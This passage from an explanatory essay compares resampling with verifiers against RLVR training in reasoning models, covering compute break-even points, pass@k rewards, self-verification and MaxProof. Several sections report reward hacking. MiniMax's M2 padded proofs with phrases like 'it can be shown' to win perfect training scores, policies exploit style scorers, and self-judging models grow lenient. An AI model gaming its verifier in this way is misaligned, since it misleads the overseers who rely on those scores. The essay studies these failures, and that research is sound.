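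DualMind-VLM's developers trained it to decide whether a question needs reasoning. It averaged 66.3% with 11.2 lines, while VL-Rethinker, whose training encouraged reasoning, averaged 66.6% with 23.4 lines. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing when to reason.

The length a model chooses doesn't always match how much reasoning a question requires. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning models wrote more as puzzles became harder, but wrote less on the hardest ones even though they had tokens left. In another, length depended more on how closely a problem resembled the training data than on how much computation it required.

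### Readable and concise answers

A correctness reward gives a correct answer the same score whether the solution takes five lines or includes pages of repetition. It also doesn't depend on whether a person can follow the reasoning, which is why DeepSeek-AI had to add separate training after R1-Zero. Length and readability are different problems, since a long chain of thought can end in a short, clear answer. If the interface hides the reasoning, the user notices only the wait and the price.

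Rewarding these qualities requires another verifier. To build their concision scorer, Wang, Li and colleagues had a large language model write concise and padded versions of existing solutions. A second model rated each version from 0.1 to 1 for repetition, irrelevant steps and length. They then trained the scorer, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 65,878 of these ratings. The scorer reflects the second model's ratings of style, and a policy could learn to exploit its mistakes. Applying the score only to correct answers prevents wrong answers from earning a reward for style.

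A system that uses resampling can discard wrong answers with a verifier, then return the shortest, clearest or most detailed of the rest, depending on the user. Since shorter responses to the same problem are more often right, preferring them might also improve accuracy, unless the verifier's false positives also tend to be short.

### Reasoning for longer than in training

A model that never wrote more than 100,000 tokens on a problem during training may or may not benefit from writing a million at inference. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes gains that stop at the amount of compute used per task in training from gains that continue past it. He calls the second kind compute extrapolation.

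A single unusually long training task would make the maximum a poor reference point, so Tillman uses a threshold N. At least 99% of the training compute went to tasks that each used no more than N. He then describes extrapolation with two numbers:

- **Ceiling:** the multiple of N at which performance stops improving. If gains end at 20 times N, the ceiling is 20.
- **Slope:** how quickly performance rises beyond N, compared with the trend below N.

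For the slope, let f be a curve fitted to performance below N. At a larger amount of compute x, the slope is the number p for which

$$\text{performance}(x)=f(N)+p\,[f(x)-f(N)].$$

If the fitted curve gives 60% at N and predicts 70% at ten times N, but the model reaches 65%, the slope is 0.5. A slope of zero means the extra compute produced no gain.

Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 gained little from responses longer than those they were trained on. He thinks AI companies began to achieve compute extrapolation only in the year before his essay, and perhaps only in some domains. He expects higher ceilings where a model can recognise small steps of progress, as in mathematics and cybersecurity. This fits AISI's finding that extra tokens help most when agents can check their work.

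Some evidence suggests that newer models can make use of more tokens than older ones. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off at some number of tokens for models from every release period, but that this number was higher in later periods. The Decoder reports that newer models gained more from extra compute than older ones in AISI's tests.

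Neither result establishes compute extrapolation, because companies could have raised the useful budget by training on longer tasks. We can't tell which happened without knowing N, the compute used per training task, and Tillman points out that people outside the companies don't know it. A curve that still rises at a million tokens shows extrapolation if N was 100,000, but not if N was ten million.

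Resampling doesn't have this training limit, because the model doesn't have to learn how to use more samples, but it is limited by the verifier.

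## Which approach gives more accuracy for the same compute?

Which approach gives more accuracy for the same compute depends mainly on how many questions the model will answer. With resampling, every question needs N responses and N checks. With RLVR, the developer trains the model once, and each question then needs only one response, which is usually longer than the base model's. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as amortising the search, because training does much of the searching in advance and later questions need less of it.

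### The break-even number of questions

To compare the two, convert every cost into tokens generated by the base model. Let s be the length of a sampled response, v the cost of checking it, ℓ the length of the trained model's response and T the cost of training. Answering Q questions then costs QN(s + v) with resampling and T + Qℓ with RLVR. The two are equal when

$$Q^*=\frac{T}{N(s+v)-\ell}.$$

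The denominator is the number of tokens that training saves on each question. The formula assumes that both methods reach the same accuracy.

Suppose that checking answers takes no compute, and that 16 samples of 1,000 tokens are as accurate as one 8,000-token response from the trained model. The trained model then uses 8,000 fewer tokens per question. If training takes as much compute as generating 100 billion tokens, the savings equal the compute spent on training after 12.5 million questions. A service that answers a million questions a day would reach that total in under two weeks, but one that answers a thousand a day would need 34 years.

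Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Resampling, tokens per question | Trained model, tokens per question | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16,000 | 8,000 | 12.5 million |
| A reward model a tenth of the base model's size checks each response | 17,600 | 8,000 | 10.4 million |
| A judge of the base model's size reads each response and writes 1,000 tokens | 48,000 | 8,000 | 2.5 million |
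| The trained model writes 15,000 tokens | 16,000 | 15,000 | 100 million |
| Eight samples are enough | 8,000 | 8,000 | Never |

The compute figures for checking use the estimate in *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), which counts two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token a reward model reads. Generating a token takes about the same number of operations per parameter.

### What a training run costs

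A large training run could realistically use 100 billion tokens. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) measures a run's sampling compute by the number of responses the policy generates, which was about 5.3 million for R1-Zero. If those responses averaged 5,000 tokens, the policy generated about 27 billion tokens.

Each of those tokens takes more compute than a token at inference, because the algorithm also has to learn from it. *From Rollouts to Recipes* (2026) approximates the compute for learning from a token as six operations per parameter, on top of the two for generating it. A token in GRPO therefore takes as much compute as four tokens at inference, which brings the total for R1-Zero to the equivalent of about 107 billion inference tokens. This total excludes failed experiments and the compute used for verification.

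Verification can take longer than the rest of a training step. In *JURY-RL* (2026), checking answers with Lean initially added about 200 seconds to a training step that otherwise took 100. The system stored the results for reuse, so the delay shrank as training went on.

Training can take less compute if it avoids questions that would teach the model little. To identify these questions, the method in *sGPO* (2026) first draws some samples to estimate how often the model solves each one. Avoiding them reduced total compute by 60% with no loss of accuracy. The same reduction would lower the break-even point in the example from 12.5 million questions to 5 million.

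### When training never pays back

Training never reduces total compute if the trained model's single response uses at least as much compute as the samples and checks it replaces. How many samples it replaces depends on its accuracy. With the verifier from the running example, choosing at random among accepted answers succeeds 48% of the time with four samples and 69% with 16. If the trained model is right 48% of the time, four samples match it using 4,000 tokens, half as many as its own response uses. If it is right 80% of the time, no number of samples can match it, so there is no break-even point.

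Resampling also doesn't always have to run all 16 samples to reach 69%. A system that draws answers one at a time and stops at the first accepted one needs fewer than four draws on average. That uses about 3,800 tokens, so training to 69% would never save compute. A perfect verifier would also reduce the compute resampling needs, since five or six samples would be enough to reach 69%.

Running all the samples at once saves time. At 50 tokens per second, 16 parallel samples of 1,000 tokens take 20 seconds, plus the time to check them. The trained model's 8,000-token response takes 160 seconds. Drawing one sample at a time takes 76 seconds on average, but 320 seconds if the system needs all 16. In this example, parallel resampling therefore uses twice as much compute as the trained model but finishes in about an eighth of the time.

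In practice, parallel generation has some overhead. *VERDICT* (2026) describes a system that generates three candidates and has three judges check them. Even with batching and a separate GPU for each judge, it takes an estimated 1.59 times as long as ordinary generation. Methods that repeatedly rewrite their own text gain less from parallel hardware. For example, the original version of power sampling took 4.1 minutes per prompt in tests by Ji and colleagues.

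### The older comparison with a larger model

Before reasoning models became common, researchers asked a similar question about model size. A larger model costs more to pretrain and more per response, so a developer could instead keep the small model and spend the difference on resampling. Snell and colleagues compared PaLM 2-S* with a model about 14 times as large. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the two systems use equal compute when the smaller one multiplies its inference compute by

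$$M+\frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{D_{\text{pre}}}{D_{\text{inf}}}\,(M-1),$$

where D_pre is the number of tokens in pretraining and D_inf the number the model will generate in use. With M = 14, a model that generates only 8% as many tokens as it was pretrained on can multiply its inference compute by 258. One that generates 11 times as many can multiply it by only 16.

The small model with extra revisions did 21.6% better than the large one, in relative terms, on easy questions with light use, and 37.2% worse on hard questions with heavy use. Snell and colleagues left out the compute used for fine-tuning because it was negligible next to pretraining. That makes sense for their question, but a comparison of resampling with RLVR has to count post-training compute, because both systems start from the same pretrained model.

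Later work makes the two decisions together. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* holds inference compute fixed, so a model with an eighth of the parameters gets eight times as many samples. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) uses a simple linear model to analyse how to split compute between training and sampling. The basic rule is to put compute into training until the next unit would help just as much if used for sampling. But training can also make each additional sample more useful, and as long as it does, the best split puts more compute into training than the basic rule suggests.

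### Ordinary models with many samples

*Think Deep, Think Fast* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ordinary models, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, with reasoning models across a range of inference budgets. The benchmarks were MATH-500, AIME 2024, GPQA and a programming test. For majority voting, the researchers drew 256 samples per question from each ordinary model and 100 from each reasoning model. They also tried best-of-N, repeated revision and several other methods, always with the model judging its own answers.

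The ordinary models stayed well behind the reasoning models even with very large amounts of compute. In the clearest comparison, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses was far more accurate than the original. Ordinary models did better only with very little compute. When the researchers cut the reasoning models' chains of thought short, accuracy fell sharply and eventually dropped below that of the ordinary models.

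A reasoning model gets no benefit from its training if it runs out of tokens before it answers. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) measures this effect within single models that can answer with or without a chain of thought. With a limit of 512 output tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model was right 56.9% of the time when it reasoned and 93.1% when it didn't. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 18.4% and 95.5%.

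*Think Deep, Think Fast* tests resampling without a separately trained verifier, which puts resampling at a disadvantage. Its compute comparison covers only inference, and nearly all of its reasoning models learned by imitating R1. The results show that reasoning models can use inference compute much better than ordinary models. They don't show how much of that advantage RLVR would have given the same models, or how many questions a model would have to answer before the compute saved at inference exceeded the compute spent on training.

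### Ordinary models with a perfect verifier

*Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, from Microsoft Research, makes the opposite assumption and gives ordinary models a perfect verifier, which picks a correct answer whenever the model has generated one. The table compares GPT-4o with the best reasoning model on each task. In SpatialMap, models answer questions about the relative positions of places on a map, and in 3SAT they look for values that satisfy a set of logical constraints.

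| Task | GPT-4o, one answer | GPT-4o, perfect choice among five | Best reasoning model, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 48.1% | 74.2% | 77.7% |
| SpatialMap | 66.4% | 78.2% | 83.8% |
| 3SAT | 13.0% | 35.1% | 96.1% |

The gap also remained large on AIME, on the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH and on finding the shortest route through a set of points.

These figures are an upper bound for any method that chooses among the same five answers. A real verifier can fall short of them because it sometimes rejects the correct answer or prefers a wrong one.

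The bound is especially loose on multiple-choice tests. GPQA questions have four options, so five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o's five answers did. The small gap on GPQA is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o with a realistic verifier could match a reasoning model. Guessing is much less likely to produce a valid solution to a 3SAT problem, and the gap on 3SAT stayed at 61 points.

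The researchers also increased the number of GPT-4o calls to as many as 256. Accuracy rose from 42% to 95% on 100 easy route problems, nearly matching o1, but barely improved on 100 hard ones. On AIME 2025, each doubling of calls raised accuracy by about the same number of points.

Reasoning models write much longer responses, so comparing models at the same number of calls does not match their compute. The study limited each GPT-4o answer to 4,096 tokens and allowed some reasoning models up to 65,536. Token use also varied widely among reasoning models. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three points of each other, but R1 used at least five times as many tokens.

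### Verification compared with imitation

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares "verifier-based" methods, which include both reinforcement learning and search over samples, with "verifier-free" methods, which train a model to copy an expert's worked solutions without any reward.

Their theorem measures how well a model uses a budget of H tokens. A response earns nothing until it reaches the correct solution, then one point for every token left in the budget. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a response that finds the solution at token 300 earns about 700 points. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

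- The base model's solutions to the same problem vary widely in how many tokens they take.
- The base model has a reasonable chance of writing a response that scores clearly above its own average.
- The expert's responses are not too different from the base model's.
- Each method gets n examples, and n grows at least in proportion to H. Imitation gets n expert solutions, while the verifier-based method gets n of the base model's own responses with their rewards.

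Under these conditions, imitation can fall short of the best such expert by at least an amount proportional to H/√n. The verifier-based method falls short by at most an amount proportional to H/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. If n equals H, the bound for imitation grows as √H while the bound for the verifier-based method stays constant. Raising the budget from 10,000 to 40,000 tokens then doubles the lower bound for imitation and leaves the other unchanged. The gap arises because rewards identify which solutions are efficient, information that a model lacks when it copies varied solutions.

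To test this, Setlur and colleagues trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on MATH. The imitation models learned to copy long solutions, each made by joining several wrong attempts and a correct one. The verification approach was best-of-N with a trained verifier. It matched imitation's accuracy with about an eighth of the inference tokens, or with less than a sixth of the training data when the token budget was fixed. Best-of-N was 4.7 points better on problems where the base model's solutions varied most, but imitation was 2.1 points better where they varied little.

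The theorem puts RL and search in the same group and does not rank them. The researchers say they don't study the difference between the two, and their experiments can't show which is better. They used search for the MATH experiment because RL with long responses took too much compute, and they tested RL only on a small artificial task.

DeepSeek-AI found that a 32-billion-parameter model learned more from imitating R1's responses than from its own reinforcement learning. This finding is also consistent with the theorem, because the theorem assumes an expert close to the base model, and R1 was much stronger than the student.

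### Comparisons from 2026

Recent comparisons hold different things fixed, and few count both training and inference. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, tested a 4-billion-parameter model that translates problems into logical constraints and checks them with a solver called Z3. They used the same 180 problems, tools, temperature and limit on solver rounds before and after training, but let the number of tokens vary:

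| Model | Attempts | At least one correct | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 84.8% | 110,900 |
| Base | 16 | 91.1% | 443,700 |
| Trained | 1 | 86.9% | 16,700 |
| Trained | 4 | 94.8% | 66,900 |

One attempt by the trained model did better than four by the base model, even with a perfect choice among the four. Its attempts were also shorter, at 16,700 tokens instead of about 27,700, because it made fewer failed solver calls and finished in fewer rounds. Training would therefore save tokens even if the base model made only one attempt. The model first imitated a teacher's verified solutions, then learned to prefer them to rejected or poorly supported ones, so this result doesn't come from RLVR.

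Papers on sampling without a verifier often fix the number of candidates instead. *Power-SMC* allows 64 and *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (2026) allows 32. Both come close to GRPO's accuracy in some settings, but they use far more compute at inference because GRPO generates a single response.

Karan and Du calculate that answering a set of questions with power sampling generates about as many tokens as one pass of GRPO training over a set of the same size, with GRPO generating eight responses per question. This comparison leaves out the compute needed to learn from the tokens, which would make the GRPO pass take about four times as much compute.

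With that correction, the earlier results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B give a rough break-even point. On MATH-500, a majority vote among 16 responses was about as accurate as one response of similar length from the GRPO model. If GRPO samples eight responses per training question, each pass over 1,000 questions uses as much compute as 32,000 ordinary responses. The trained model saves 15 responses per question, so it recovers the compute for each pass after answering about 2,100 questions. This is far below the 12.5 million in the first example because the run was small and training barely lengthened the responses.

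Extra sampling doesn't always improve accuracy on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests power sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling. Across the AIME tests, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% with ordinary sampling to 22.4% with power sampling.

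The most complete compute comparison is for image generation. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained using a form of GRPO. Both models use the same compute per image, so best-of-16 takes about 16 times as much compute as one image from the trained model. At that rate, generating one image with the trained model instead of using best-of-16 saves 1,000 GPU-hours for about every 134,000 prompts. Training reportedly took about 2,000 GPU-hours, so the savings would match the training compute after about 267,000 prompts.

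The trained model was slightly more accurate when people judged the images. A vision-language verifier chose the best of 16 images for each of 398 prompts, and people judged its choice correct for 70.4% of them, compared with 75.9% for a single image from the trained model. The gap depended on the judge. An automatic judge similar to the training reward scored the trained model 10.8 points higher, while one similar to the verifier scored best-of-16 half a point higher.

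The results also differed greatly between prompts, which the average doesn't show. For the four fifths of prompts that didn't specify a position, best-of-16 was about as good as the trained model. For those that did, such as a request for one object to the left of another, people found a correct image among eight from the original model 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time.

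## What is gained by using verifiers in both training and inference?

A developer can train a policy with a verifier, then draw several answers from it and have a verifier choose among them. Training makes each sample more likely to be correct, and selection can find a correct answer when a single sample would have been wrong. The two gains overlap, because selection adds little on questions the policy already solves almost every time. Training can also reduce the variety of solutions that selection relies on.

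### Why the gains don't simply add up

Take two problems and the verifier from the running example. The base model is right on 20% of samples for each problem. Two differently trained models have almost the same pass@1, but one has concentrated its success on the first problem. If the system chooses at random among accepted answers, the results are:

| Model | Right on problem 1 | Right on problem 2 | One sample, no verifier | 4 samples | 16 samples |
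|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 20% | 20% | 48% | 69% |
| Narrowly trained | 90% | 2% | 46% | 52% | 56% |
| Broadly trained | 60% | 30% | 45% | 77% | 86% |

Drawing sixteen samples adds 49 points to the base model's score but only 10 to the narrowly trained model's, so the base model ends up ahead. On problem 2, most of the answers the verifier accepts from the narrowly trained model are wrong. A developer could not have used pass@1 to choose between the two trained models, because their scores differ by only one point.

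### Training for success among k samples

Ordinary RLVR rewards each response separately, so it encourages a high pass@1. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, instead reward a response for its contribution to a set of k attempts. If c of n responses to a question are correct, response i gets the reward

$$r_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{k}{n} & \text{if it is correct}\\[2ex]\dfrac{k}{n}\left[1-\dbinom{n-1-c}{k-1}\Big/\dbinom{n-1}{k-1}\right] & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

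This formula comes from considering every possible group of k responses out of the n. Each response belongs to a share k/n of the groups. If the response is correct, all of those groups succeed. If it is wrong, only the groups that also contain a correct response succeed, and the term in square brackets is the fraction of those groups that do.

What matters for training is the difference between the two rewards. With eight responses per question, it is:

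| Correct responses | Reward if correct, k = 4 | Reward if wrong, k = 4 | Difference, k = 4 | Difference, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.125 |

With k = 4, training gives almost no weight to a question once half the responses are correct, and concentrates on questions that the policy rarely solves. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) describes this as multiplying the ordinary update by the chance that the other k − 1 samples all fail. For k = 4, that chance is 51% if the policy is right on 20% of samples and 0.1% if it is right on 90%. As in GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group with no correct response.

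Walder and Karkhanis trained two models for different values of k, using a version of the reward with less random variation. The accuracy (%) on MATH was:

| Model | Trained for | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | k = 1 | 22.2 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | k = 8 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | k = 1 | 51.2 | 55.4 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | k = 8 | 48.6 | 59.0 | 61.9 |

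Training for eight samples raised pass@16 by five to six points but lowered pass@1 by about two, so a product that returns a single sample would be correct less often. Gradually changing k, the number of samples trained for, can improve both measures, according to Walder and Karkhanis. Pass@16 counts a question as solved if any of the 16 samples is correct, so getting the full gain in practice would require a perfect selector. An imperfect one would gain less, because the extra successes come on questions where wrong answers outnumber correct ones.

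The method extends to graded rewards, where the aim is to raise the best score among k samples. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a change that makes the advantages average to zero, which is meant to keep this training stable.

### Teaching one model to solve and to check

GRPO uses each graded response for an update and then throws it away. *Putting the Value Back in RL* introduces RL^V, which uses the same responses again to teach the model to verify:

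1. The policy writes solutions, and an answer checker grades them.
2. Reinforcement learning updates the policy as usual.
3. The same model reads each question and solution and learns to predict "Yes" if the solution is correct and "No" if it isn't.

Training combines the two objectives, with λ setting the weight on verification:

$$J=J_{\text{RL}}+\lambda J_{\text{verify}}.$$

At inference, the model writes several solutions and scores each one by the probability it gives to "Yes". The scoring needs no second model or written check.

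The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH with and without the verification objective. They prompted the model trained without it to judge its own solutions. With 512 samples per question, the model trained with the objective (RL^V) was 4% more accurate on MATH-500, and needed up to 32 times fewer samples to match the other model. (The paper's abstract reports an accuracy gain of over 20%, far more than in this direct comparison.) On GPQA's physics questions, the gain was more than 10%.

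Another test separates better solving from better selection. Training raised the model's pass@1 from 34.1% to 58.6%. But when the trained verifier chose among enough of the untrained model's solutions, the result was close to the trained model's. Most of the trained model's advantage was therefore that it needed fewer samples. The verifier came from the same training run, so this doesn't mean the developer could have skipped training.

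Learning to verify can make a model worse at solving problems. With GRPO, increasing λ raised verification accuracy from about 50% to 80% but lowered pass@1 from about 54% to 35%. A related algorithm that compares each reward with the average of the other rewards in its group avoided most of this loss.

Verifier scores can also control how long a reasoning model works. RL^V can start with responses of 1,024 tokens and move to 2,048 and then 4,096 if the winning answer's score is too low. Kim and colleagues built a version of their verifier that reads the intermediate answers of all parallel responses and stops every response once one answer scores high enough. It reached the same peak accuracy as verifiers that score responses separately, in less than half the time.

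### Reasoning backwards from the answer

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (October 2026) trains a second model for use in both training and inference. Given a question and an answer, this inverse model writes the reasoning that connects them. It learns from the original model's correct responses, with a penalty unless it assigns clearly higher probability to their reasoning than to the reasoning in wrong responses. Without that penalty, it tended to ignore the answer.

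For post-training, the inverse model writes reasoning for questions with known answers. The developer keeps the reasoning that leads the original model to the right answer and trains the original model to imitate it. This can help even with questions the original model never solves. The inverse model produced usable reasoning for 30% of them.

The experiments started from Qwen3-0.6B after GRPO had stopped improving it. On Countdown puzzles that this model solved at most a quarter of the time, further training gave these results (%):

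| Further training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 38 | 64 |
| Imitating its own correct responses | 13 | 50 | 75 |
| More GRPO | 23 | 59 | 79 |
| Mostly imitating the inverse model | 19 | 64 | 87 |

More GRPO was best for a single answer, while the inverse model was better for a system that samples eight or more.

The inverse model selects among answers by scoring how probable the original model's reasoning is, given the question and the proposed answer. Its large advantage over majority voting on Countdown, described earlier, requires few samples. With about four samples instead of 32, it still chose correctly 96% of the time on the same puzzles. But a Countdown answer is a complete arithmetic expression, so it reveals much of the solution, and a simple program can check it anyway.

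On GSM8K, a more realistic test, the inverse model scored 76.5% and the vote scored 75.4%, a difference within the noise. The inverse model was right twice as often when the correct answer was in the minority, but it also rejected some correct majority answers. The selection tests used the model from before the extra imitation, so they don't show how much the two uses achieve together.

### MaxProof

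Mathematical proofs are harder to check because they have no final answer to compare with a key. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the Chinese company MiniMax's own account of a system that trains a model, M3, to write, check and repair proofs, then uses all three skills in a search.

The first stage of training teaches the model to write proofs. Language models from outside the company act as the main verifiers, and each proof goes through four steps:

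1. Fixed rules give zero to obviously bad outputs, such as excessively long ones.
2. A model rewrites the proof in a standard format, so that style has less effect on the score.
3. Three differently configured verifiers score it. Some use a marking scheme and others look for errors without one.
4. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

Taking the lowest score rejects more correct proofs but lets through far fewer wrong ones. If three verifiers each had the error rates of the running example, and their errors were independent, all three would accept 73% of correct answers and only 0.1% of wrong ones. Precision would rise from 69% to over 99%. Real verifiers share some errors, so the actual benefit is smaller.

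The next two stages reuse the proofs and verdicts from the first. To learn verification, a model has to list a proof's errors and then give a verdict. Its reward is

$$R=0.7\,R_{\text{error}}+0.3\,R_{\text{verdict}},$$

so guessing the verdict without finding the errors earns little. To learn repair, another model rewrites flawed proofs after reading a list of their errors, and then trains on the rewrites that the verifier approves. MiniMax then merged the three skills into M3.

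In a typical configuration, the search works as follows:

1. M3 writes 32 proofs and checks each one four times.
2. It picks four promising but different proofs that still have errors.
3. For each of these, it writes one version that repairs the errors and another that takes a new approach. The prompt includes summaries of other attempts.
4. It checks the new proofs and adds them to the collection.
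5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for up to ten rounds, stopping early once two proofs have passed all four of their checks.
6. The best proofs enter a knockout tournament, with three votes deciding each comparison.

The search can therefore produce up to 112 proofs and 448 checks per problem. Requiring two perfect proofs before stopping makes it less likely that a single false positive ends the search. The tournament then separates proofs with similar scores. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) notes that a knockout needs only n − 1 comparisons for n proofs, although comparing every pair is more accurate. For 32 proofs, a knockout takes 31 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 496.

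MiniMax tested M3 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Each has six problems worth seven points. The one-attempt scores come from Sawant's *MaxProof* (2026), a summary of the paper:

| Competition | One attempt | With search | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 27/42 | 35/42 | 8 points |
| USAMO 2026 | 26/42 | 36/42 | 10 points |

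Both scores with search are above the human gold-medal threshold. The one-attempt scores already include the effect of proof training, so comparing them with the search scores measures only what search adds. Measuring the gain from proof training would require the same two scores for a version of M3 trained without it.

Search found a full-mark proof for nine of the 12 problems. Sawant attributes one of the three failures to a missing idea that search never found. In the other two, the system had a proof worth six points but returned a worse one. A stronger model needs less of this help. *Generate, Critique, Repair*, from Engineer's Codex, reports that on IMOProofBench, a set of proof problems, GPT-5.5 scored 90.85 in one attempt and M3 scored 67.40.

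### When one verifier does both jobs

M3 learned to check proofs by reproducing the same verdicts that had been used to train it to write proofs. If some kind of argument was wrongly approved in those verdicts, M3 may have learned both to write it and to accept it when checking.

The extreme case is the earlier example with repeated errors and a weak penalty. The policy ends up writing only answers that the verifier accepts, and 69% of them are right. Using the same verifier to select among them would not raise accuracy. A second verifier with the same error rates but independent errors would raise it to 95%.

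MiniMax had a similar problem with its previous model, M2, which it trained with a single verifier. The proofs grew from 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and most came to use the same headings. Some covered gaps with phrases such as "it can be shown". The share of proofs that scored high in training but low with an independent scorer rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. Sawant reports that the training verifier eventually gave 99% of proofs a perfect score, while an independent judge gave them an average of 0.55 out of 1. Because almost all the proofs had the same score, using that verifier to choose the best one would have been close to choosing at random.

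Random errors have a different effect. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, used the same verifiers to train a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and, separately, to select among 32 answers from the untrained model. One verifier was exact, one had 10% of its verdicts reversed, and one checked only the answer's format:

| Verifier | Selection accuracy | Share of possible gain | Accuracy after training (two runs) | Share of possible gain |
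|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 77.2% | 100% | 44.4% (one run) | 100% |
| 10% reversed | 53.1% | 57% | 42.1%, 45.9% | 91%, 106% |
| Format only | 21.3% | About 1% | 26.0%, 22.5% | 30%, 16% |

The random errors removed almost none of the gain from training but nearly half the gain from selection. Selection with the noisy verifier was still more accurate than training with the exact one, but it used 32 samples per question, and the training runs were short. These results suggest that if errors are random, a developer with one noisy verifier and one reliable one should use the noisy one for training and the reliable one for selection.

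The overlap is greatest when a model is rewarded according to its own verdicts. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that a training update can then raise the reward just by making the model a more lenient judge. Its remedies include training the judge on labelled examples and penalising it for approving answers that fail. RL^V avoids this problem because its rewards come from an answer checker.

Keeping the verifier fixed doesn't solve the problem either. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a fixed verifier made more errors as the policy improved, while one trained alongside the policy made fewer. Freezing the verifier also lowered the policy's performance on all five benchmarks.

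### Tests with independent verifiers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured what they call verifier gain:

$$\text{gain}=\text{precision}-\text{accuracy of the model being checked}.$$

In the running example this is 69 − 20, or 49 points. A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

Models gained the least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking answers from related models, and the most from checking answers from unrelated ones. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models. The gains were largest in mathematics and logic.

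Training a model to reason reduced the benefit of having it check its own answers but made it more useful for checking answers from unrelated models. One likely reason self-checking helps less is that reasoning models already check their work as they write, which leaves fewer errors for another check to find. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of responses, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

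An independent verifier can also reveal problems that the training verifier misses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained with a weak verifier peaked on HealthBench after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A policy trained with a stronger verifier kept improving.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) shows how badly a system can underestimate its own error rate without such a check. A small model answered questions, and a verifier sent the answers it rejected to a stronger model for correction. The researchers then trained the small model on the corrections. The verifier's estimate of the share of wrong answers reaching users stayed at about 3%, while the true share rose from 14% to as much as 32%.

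In this experiment, the small model got worse because it was trained on hard examples in an unfamiliar style, not because it learned to deceive the verifier. The verifier could not show this decline because every answer it wrongly accepted counted as correct. The trajectory comes from a single run.

The stronger verifier missed fewer errors but also rejected some correct answers. On hard MATH problems, GPT-4.1 accepted fewer than 10% of wrong answers, compared with 42% for GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so the system had to send nearly half its questions to the expensive model.

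A developer can test a verifier for use in both inference and training before any training begins. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures selection error, which is how often a verifier prefers the worse of two responses. Such a mistake makes best-of-N return the worse response and can make training reinforce it. In a task where a model had to explain its decisions, a verifier that checked only the decision had a selection error of 50%, no better than chance, because good and bad explanations could accompany the same decision. A test before training can't rule out errors that appear only after the policy changes, so the developer still needs an independent check later.

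### Parallel search in deployed systems

Some systems built on commercial models combine sampling with separate checking. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Aletheia, a mathematics research agent that runs on Google's Gemini Deep Think. In repeated rounds, one part generates solutions, another verifies them and a third revises them. This description doesn't include the number of candidates or the verifier's error rates, so it can't show how much of the performance comes from the underlying model.

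The amount of search varies greatly between systems that publish their settings. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows DeepSeekMath-V2, an earlier proof system, in writing 128 proofs and checking each one 64 times. That is 8,192 checks before the first revision, compared with 128 in MaxProof's typical configuration. MiniMax says developers can adjust MaxProof's settings to the problem's difficulty and the available compute.
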